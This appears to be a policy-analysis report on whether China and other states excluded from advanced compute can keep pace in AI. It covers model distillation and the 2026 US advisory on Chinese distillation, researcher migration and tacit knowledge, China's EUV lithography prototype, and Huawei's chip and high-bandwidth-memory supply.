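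*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes several examples of distillation that Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for further training of an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of compute because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and then reuse it. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

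DeepSeek's own experiment gives the clearest measure of how much of a model's ability distillation transfers. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples from R1. Ho estimates that these examples contain roughly 4 billion tokens, or word fragments. The table compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

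| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as its teacher on MATH, but only about 70% as high on the two harder tests. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. The difference in size is larger than it appears in the table, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses only some of them for each word.

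How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Ho finds that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than usual for their GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores. This suggests that a single test is a poor guide, so Ho also looks for cases where a model kept its abilities across many subjects. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can make compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks.

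### Can better methods make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Many Chinese and open-model companies have roughly a tenth of the compute of their largest American rivals. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Ho considers whether such companies could compensate by inventing better methods, copying existing ones or distilling from stronger models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps these companies more than it helps their larger rivals.

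Companies with more compute are probably better placed to invent new methods, because testing ideas takes compute and some of the best ideas work well only at large scale. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models. However, a shortage of compute does push researchers to look for savings, and DeepSeek has produced well-regarded methods for reducing memory use and for reinforcement learning. A leading company may also be slower to try a risky idea when each training run costs so much.

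Copying helps more, but it works in both directions, since OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers too. It also takes time, because a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving its own models. MiniMax and Z.ai have large experiment budgets, so copying hasn't replaced research either.

Distillation is the one approach that clearly favours the follower, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. It also requires little data. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million. But a student much smaller than its teacher loses abilities, as the Qwen results show, and a distilled model may do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.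 A developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. The leader can also refuse to sell access to its best model.

Ho tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold but probably doesn't close it, even with help from copying. If "several" means four, a 2.5-fold gap remains. At the growth rate used above, a 15-fold rise in effective compute each year, distillation would cut the follower's lag from ten months to about four. Both lags fall within the range measured for open models. That agreement is weak evidence, because the fourfold gain is a guess and the tenfold gap refers to companies' total spending on compute rather than to their training runs.

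### The dispute over Chinese distillation

American companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million of Claude's responses through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. The White House made a similar accusation in April.

The most detailed version came on September 8 in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It named those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies allegedly hid their activity by buying access through unofficial resellers,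 spreading requests over many accounts and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also allegedly asked models to narrate the reasoning behind an answer, to get at steps that the provider keeps hidden.

The advisory specifies who took data from which model but doesn't establish how much the data helped. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek used distilled data to train V3 and R1. Most of the American models it allegedly distilled, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after the original R1 and could have helped only with later versions. Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Fable 5's answers probably influenced only the last stage of training.

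The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting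 where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If Ho's guess is about right, the official could be correct that distillation accounts for much of the narrowing. But it can't account for most of what the models can do, because the companies still had to pretrain large models and run their own reinforcement learning.

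The answer matters for how long China's progress would last if it lost access to American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation. The agencies' advisory suggests that providers should secretly give worse answers to customers they suspect. No such measure can stop a state from distilling an open-weight model that it runs on its own chips. The state could make smaller models for its own needs that way, but the model it distilled would already trail the frontier by several months.

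## Researchers and the engineering knowledge they carry

A state that can't learn a method from papers or from another model's answers can try to hire someone who has used it. An engineer can start work in another country within months. But a company that recruits an engineer from a leading laboratory often can't repeat what the engineer's old team did, because each member knew only part of the work and nobody had written much of it down. A state's gain from recruitment therefore depends on how many people the know-how is divided among and whether they can use it in a new place.

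### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known figures on where AI researchers work come from NeurIPS, a conference that accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) records where researchers with papers at the 2022 conference took their first degrees and where they worked, and compares the results with those for 2019. It counts the country of the first degree as a researcher's home country. The table combines its figures with others from the same two surveys, quoted in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

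| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Worked outside home country | 55% | 42% |

China seems to have gained mainly by training more researchers and keeping them at home, since few of those already in the United States went back. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at a US institution. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share moving to China could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%.

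Even a few returning researchers can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023.

China can also staff a leading laboratory largely with people who have never worked abroad. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to V4 in April 2026. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could identify, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only 80 had ever had a US affiliation, often a brief one. Zegart and Johnston's earlier study of the first five papers, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63% of the contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the United States.

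Of the DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, whereas 87% of the Chinese researchers in the Carnegie sample stayed in the United States. The figures differ mostly because the studies counted different people. The Carnegie study started with people who were in the United States. The Hoover study started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so it leaves out anyone who moved to California and never worked with DeepSeek. The Carnegie figure is therefore the better estimate of how many researchers return to China, while the Hoover figures are more useful for judging how much a Chinese company depends on those who do.

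Both studies count people who publish papers. They therefore miss much of the staff of closed American laboratories, who publish less than they used to, and probably undercount the engineers who keep large clusters running.

### What draws researchers and what holds them back

According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says Chinese researchers are also attracted by access to much more compute and the chance to work alongside other talented people.

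A rich state could match researchers' pay. Thirty-one people have worked on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers. Paying a team of that size $1 million each would cost $31 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute for research and training in 2025. Matching the compute would be much harder, and a shortage of chips can also lead to a shortage of researchers, because those who moved to a state with few chips would have little to work with.

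A country can train many AI workers and still lose them, as India has. According to ThePrint, AI skills appear in Indian LinkedIn profiles at three times the global average. Yet in 2025 India had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in Stanford's data, more than double Canada's. An excluded state without leading companies of its own would probably face the same problem.

Governments also restrict movement. Since 2018, Chinese students in the United States have faced visa delays, proposals to ban them and searches of their devices at the border. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and that it fell 80% in the last year alone. About half of the total decline therefore came in that year. More researchers still enter the country than leave it (Fortune, 2026),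 so the United States is still adding to its lead in people, but more slowly.

China limits foreign travel by some senior people in its AI industry. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials extended travel controls in September to founders of well-known start-ups and leading figures at private AI companies. Some senior people at Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed approval to go abroad, and now the spouses and children of some executives need it even for short trips. These controls are not a complete ban, but AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that separate rules, which took effect on September 15, allow exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

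Chinese companies can still publish the weights of their best models, but the people who made those models need permission to travel. Beijing evidently thinks these people know things a foreigner can't get from the weights. Recruiting from DeepSeek or Moonshot would also be an obvious way for a third country to learn how to train a large model with limited compute, and the travel controls make that harder.

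### Why written instructions are often not enough

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle, where a cyclist stays upright at a given angle of lean by following a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Nobody learns to ride from that rule, and most people who can ride have never heard of it.

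Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy, store and send as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. It includes skills like cycling, which may be impossible to describe, as well as engineering tricks that may be tacit only because nobody has noticed that they matter.

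In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1970, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and found that none had succeeded using only written sources or the help of a go-between who had never built one. The successful groups had all been in contact with people who had a working laser, usually over some time, but such contact was not always enough.

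One difficulty was that an electrical lead had to be short, which early builders didn't know. A scientist who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right by accident, while one who worked from a circuit diagram could get it wrong and not know why the laser failed. Once builders understood the problem, they could state the solution in a sentence.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because states have stolen detailed designs. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers' computer programs only approximated an explosion, so they needed judgement to know when to trust the results. They acquired it over years by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with actual tests.

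MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long other countries took to build a bomb. The American project had taken about three years. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its copy until 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947 and tested one in 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory. The two sociologists argued that if tests stopped and the experienced designers retired, the ability to design such weapons could fade and a later generation would have to partly reinvent it. They made the same case to newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

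The Soviet and British dates are weaker evidence than they look. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage large construction projects among the things a nuclear programme needs. Both countries had to produce their own plutonium, which took years regardless of what their designers knew. Both also succeeded, so the history suggests that missing know-how can delay a determined state by some years, but not that it can stop it permanently.

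### Know-how in training large models

Training a leading model resembles testing a weapon in that each attempt is expensive, few people have taken part in one, and a small unrecorded detail can ruin the result. Researchers rely heavily on experience to keep a large run stable, find out why one has failed, and judge which experiments are worth running.

*PaLM* (2022), by Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, gives an example of instability in training a large Google language model. About 20 times during training, the model's prediction error suddenly jumped. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. To check whether those batches were faulty, they trained on the same data from a different saved copy, and no jump occurred. The jumps came from the combination of particular data and a particular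 state of the model, so nobody could have found the problem by inspecting the data alone.

That fix was tacit knowledge until Google published it. Other companies have turned their experience into documents and software. Zhang, Roller and colleagues released the logbook of Meta's 175-billion-parameter model with *OPT* (2022), and reported that hardware failures had forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Meta later trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant manual work.

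Judgement about experiments is harder to write down. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods look unimpressive in a small test and show their benefit only in a large run. Papers also rarely list failed ideas. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ideas and finds five that work. A researcher who remembers those five could save a new employer most of the other 95 experiments. Confidentiality agreements forbid sharing such knowledge, but they are hard to enforce across borders. Experiments use most of the compute that developers buy for research, so knowing which ideas work may be the most valuable knowledge a recruit can bring to a company with few chips.

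The speed of several newcomers is evidence against this. Elon Musk's xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and a month later xAI released Grok 3, which was competitive with the best models available. Neither company could have come so close to the frontier in two years if the know-how for large training runs took as long to acquire as a weapons designer's judgement.

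But their histories don't show that experience is unnecessary. The founders of xAI included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Yang had published with leading researchers in the United States before founding Moonshot. DeepSeek is a harder case for the theory, because so many of its researchers had never worked abroad. But High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had already run large clusters of AI chips for several years, and DeepSeek's researchers could read other companies' papers and learn from their models' answers. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan also credited Chinese companies with real innovations, which American researchers recognise in their papers.

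The most likely explanation is that a few dozen experienced people can train the rest, provided they have a large cluster to practise on. Successful newcomers, such as the Emirates with Falcon-40B, are also easier to remember than those that fell short.

A newcomer with enough chips can also make up for some lack of skill. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, meaning xAI used more compute than a better method would have needed. An excluded state has less room for such waste, so it depends more on people who know how to use chips well, especially if it has very few.

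Know-how also needs practice, so engineers in a state that never trains a large model will gradually become less familiar with the problems that arise at that scale. The cap on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose would have a similar effect on the agreement's members. Their engineers would keep the logs and software from earlier runs, which is more than the weapons designers had, but some of their judgement would presumably fade during a pause of many years. Members that returned to large training runs might need a year or two to regain it.

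### The Chinese extreme-ultraviolet prototype

Chipmaking is a much harder test of whether recruits can bring know-how with them. Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of these machines. Each one costs around $250 million, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

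Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a government-run project in Shenzhen, which Huawei helps coordinate, had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

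The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who had the relevant knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints than current staff. China's wider campaign to attract chip experts offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. One engineer received an identity card in a false name and, once inside, met former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. The people who described the project to Reuters thought reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

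The project is also trying to make some of the veterans' knowledge explicit. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from lithography machines and put them back together while a camera at each desk records them. They earn a bonus if the reassembly succeeds. The recordings could save the next group from working out each step again, although they can't capture everything an experienced engineer notices by touch or sound.

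#### Where the project stands

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had not produced any working chips as of August 2026. At a press event in late September, the Huawei executive Richard Yu said that China was developing EUV machines but for now relied on the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type (IT之家, *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发*, 2026).

In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made, and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) found that the light source's reported performance was far below what commercial production requires. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that such announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States that its export controls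 are pointless.

Forecasts for the Shenzhen project range from 2028 to the late 2030s, largely because they refer to different milestones. The government's target for making working chips on the prototype is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) forecast large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines in 2037 to 2039, 12 to 14 years after the 2025 prototype, using ASML's history as a guide. Analysts at the bank UBS put Chinese lithography at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004 and expect no viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

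The project could finish sooner than the 12-to-14-year estimate, which comes from a single company's experience. ASML spent time on ideas that didn't work, such as making the light from liquid xenon before it switched to droplets of tin. Chinese engineers can skip those ideas, and they have generous state funding. But their suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were, so the project could also take longer.

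#### Why hiring ASML's engineers was not enough

The ASML veterans brought a large part of the know-how, but no single company has all of it. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, takes months to produce them. Former ASML engineers know what a mirror has to do, but most have never made one. Reuters's sources blamed the prototype's weakness mainly on the difficulty of getting optics like those from Zeiss.

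The same problem affects China's older type of machine. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the country's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses of a kind that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Hiring some of Zeiss's staff might help, but the project would then need the people who make Zeiss's polishing and measuring equipment, and so on down the supply chain.

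Toolmakers also learn from their customers. ASML developed its EUV machines over more than a decade with chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, and TSMC's EUV manager described the two companies as one team. Engineers had to process real wafers, find the faults and work out whether the lithography machine or another step had caused them. Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to try domestic machines because ASML's older models produce more usable chips. Low and colleagues therefore consider regular use of domestic machines in Chinese factories a much better sign of progress than the announcement of a new prototype.

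Recruitment has worked better where a company could buy the equipment. Liang Mong Song left TSMC, later worked for Samsung, and went on to help run SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Low and colleagues credit Liang and the engineers who followed with turning SMIC into a global competitor. These engineers had experience running a chip factory, and SMIC could import most of the machines they knew how to use, whereas the Shenzhen team has to make the machine itself.

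AI training differs from lithography mostly in scale. DeepSeek's seven main papers had 356 authors in all, only 31 of whom worked on every paper. These researchers used chips and networking equipment that other companies had already developed. China's lithography project involves thousands of engineers across many companies and institutes, and it still lacks suppliers that match ASML's. No state could recruit ASML's entire supply chain, though a Gulf state could realistically recruit a team like DeepSeek's.

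### AI systems as a substitute for experience

AI systems that write software and diagnose faults could reduce the need to recruit people with those skills. If a model has an engineer's skill, that skill can spread as easily as the model's weights. Besides learning from what engineers have written down, a model can also gain skill by practice, much as a person does, through reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that has to run.

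Debugging fits this kind of training well. Software errors occur constantly, and when a program that used to crash now works, that is a clear signal that the fix succeeded. A state could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is strong at command-line work, to help set up a cluster or find out why a training job stopped. Its weaker results in physics suggest it would be less reliable on unfamiliar scientific questions.

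Instability in a very large training run is harder to practise on. Few such runs happen, each costs millions of dollars, and companies rarely publish their logs. A model can help by reading thousands of measurements and suggesting causes, but somebody has to decide whether to act on the advice, and a wrong guess could waste days on thousands of chips. Choosing experiments is harder still to practise, since it may take months to find out whether an idea was good. The leading laboratories have the most records of past experiments and can use them to train models for their own staff.

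Newcomers probably gain more than the leaders from AI help with routine engineering, because the leaders already have people who can do it. AI help with research may benefit the leaders more. Epoch AI pointed out in April 2026 that leading companies can run more copies of better models to speed up their own work. It thought the gains so far might be noticeable and expected them to grow over the next few years, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. An excluded state would have to use an open model that was several months old, and it couldn't use the chips running that model for training.

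The most convincing evidence that AI can replace experienced researchers would be a competitive model built with AI help by a team that had never done a large training run. DeepSeek and xAI don't provide that evidence, since both had experienced staff and began before AI systems could do much of this work. For now, a state would be sensible to treat AI as a way to help a small expert team do more rather than as a replacement for the team.

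In chipmaking, AI can help with only part of the problem. EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, and Low and colleagues expect coding agents to help with this software and with measurement systems. Better simulations could replace some physical tests, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. But somebody still has to polish the mirrors, run the light source long enough to see whether it fails, and process real wafers.

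A simple calculation shows how much the physical work matters. Suppose that getting from the prototype to commercial production would normally take 13 years, half of it spent on software, design and analysis and half on physical work. If AI made the first half ten times faster, the project would still take a little over seven years:

6.5 ÷ 10 + 6.5 = 7.15 years

Even infinitely fast software work would save only another eight months, so AI would also have to speed up the physical experiments to bring commercial production much closer. The equal split is an assumption, and Low and colleagues regard the effect of AI as one of the largest uncertainties in their forecast.

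## Chip fabrication and the supply of AI chips

A finished extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine would let China perform only one of the steps needed to make an AI chip. Each step has a handful of capable suppliers, and the step with the least capacity limits how many chips can be made. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, is currently limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. States with no chip industry have to buy from a supplier with chips to spare, and China has none to spare in 2026.

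### From design to finished chip

Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips but don't manufacture them. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, while Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC. The manufacturer prints the circuits on a wafer, layer by layer, and then cuts it into rectangles called dies. A logic die does the calculations. Lithography machines can't print one larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one chip.

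A logic die sits idle if data doesn't reach it quickly enough, so leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking thin memory dies. In the last stage, packaging, a company mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them. A mistake during packaging can waste all the good parts already in the package.

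The table shows who controls each stage, drawing mainly on Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's prospects.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Early domestic machines, not yet competitive |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

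China is strongest in packaging, because foreign chip companies have outsourced simpler assembly work there for decades. Its weakness in lithography affects every logic die it makes. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which slows production and adds chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

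### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random and any defect is fatal, the yield, or share of dies that work, is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. A × D is therefore the average number of defects on a die, and the formula gives the chance that a particular die has none. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, but 0.2 per square centimetre will serve as an illustration. For dies of 665 mm² and 400 mm²:

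exp(−6.65 × 0.2) = 26%

exp(−4.00 × 0.2) = 45%

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, has two of about 400 mm². At the assumed defect rate, the smaller size gives 1.7 times as much working silicon from the same wafer. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields of below 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC on similar processes. Yields also depend on the chip's design, and designers can save some dies by switching off the damaged part.

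Smaller dies also make a weaker chip. Epoch AI counts a 950 as about half an H100 and the older 910C as about three-quarters. This comparison overstates the 910C's advantage, because the 950 can work with 8-bit numbers directly and the 910C can't. Even so, Huawei has given up some of the performance it could get from foreign-made dies for a chip that SMIC can make in large numbers.

### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

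Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's central estimate, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, up from 4.5 million. Epoch's researchers built the Huawei figure from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 |
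| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. This puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip has six to seven times the rated performance of Huawei's.

The exact mix is uncertain, especially the amount of smuggled memory, but removing all 80,000 chips in the last row would barely change the result. The total also matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Counting other companies wouldn't change the comparison much in China's favor. Huawei makes roughly 80% of the AI compute that China produces, so adding its domestic rivals would raise the national total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The American total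 would grow too, since Google and others design their own chips.

If compute keeps doubling every nine months, a 26-fold gap in annual output equals a lag of about three and a half years. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same research, puts Huawei around four years behind in both chip performance and total production. That is much longer than the four-to-ten-month lag for open-weight models.

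Nvidia's software, CUDA, is more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, so developers usually get more of the rated speed from Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Nvidia's lead is smaller when price is taken into account. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000, which is a guess, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computation per dollar but the same memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) per dollar.

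### Why memory is the bottleneck

Each time a model produces a word fragment, the chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the logic die again. Adding logic doesn't help when this transfer is the bottleneck. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best solution, but the three leading manufacturers can't make enough of it even for the customers they are permitted to supply. Nvidia alone takes about 52% of the world's supply in 2026.

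China's present supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes largely from a stockpile. Before American restrictions on HBM sales took effect around the end of 2024, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks, mostly older ones from Samsung. Huawei's 910C chip uses 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before any losses. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share during 2026.

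After that, Huawei will depend on memory made in China or smuggled in. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Finished chips come about five months after the memory wafers, and Huawei has to compete for the memory with Cambricon, Alibaba and others.

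Huawei designed the 950 around this shortage. The 950PR uses slower memory (1.6 terabytes a second) and handles the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's text. That stage involves a lot of calculation for each piece of data, so memory speed matters less. The 950DT has HBM that carries 4 terabytes a second and suits the second stage, when the model writes its answer and has to reread its weights constantly. Huawei can save its HBM for the work that needs it most, but customers have to manage two kinds of chip.

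Prices also reflect the shortage. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in October 2026, citing Reuters, that provisional quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months. The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. More expensive HBM was the main cause.

### Why weaker chips matter more by 2028

To see what limits Huawei without foreign memory, Epoch AI compared the chips it could make using only Chinese HBM with Nvidia's whole output. The gap between them is the product of two ratios, namely how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

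2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In 2026, nearly all of the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from the quantity of memory. By 2028, CXMT's new production closes much of the gap in memory quantity, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte more than triples. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would then be about 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

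Nvidia's advantage over Huawei grows because it can improve its chips in more ways. Its transistors are already denser, and TSMC plans to fit more dies into each package. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly also stack two layers of logic, which would give it nearly four times as many transistors per unit of area as Huawei's chips of that year. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, so Huawei has to get most of its gains from using larger dies or more of them, and the yield problem makes both harder.

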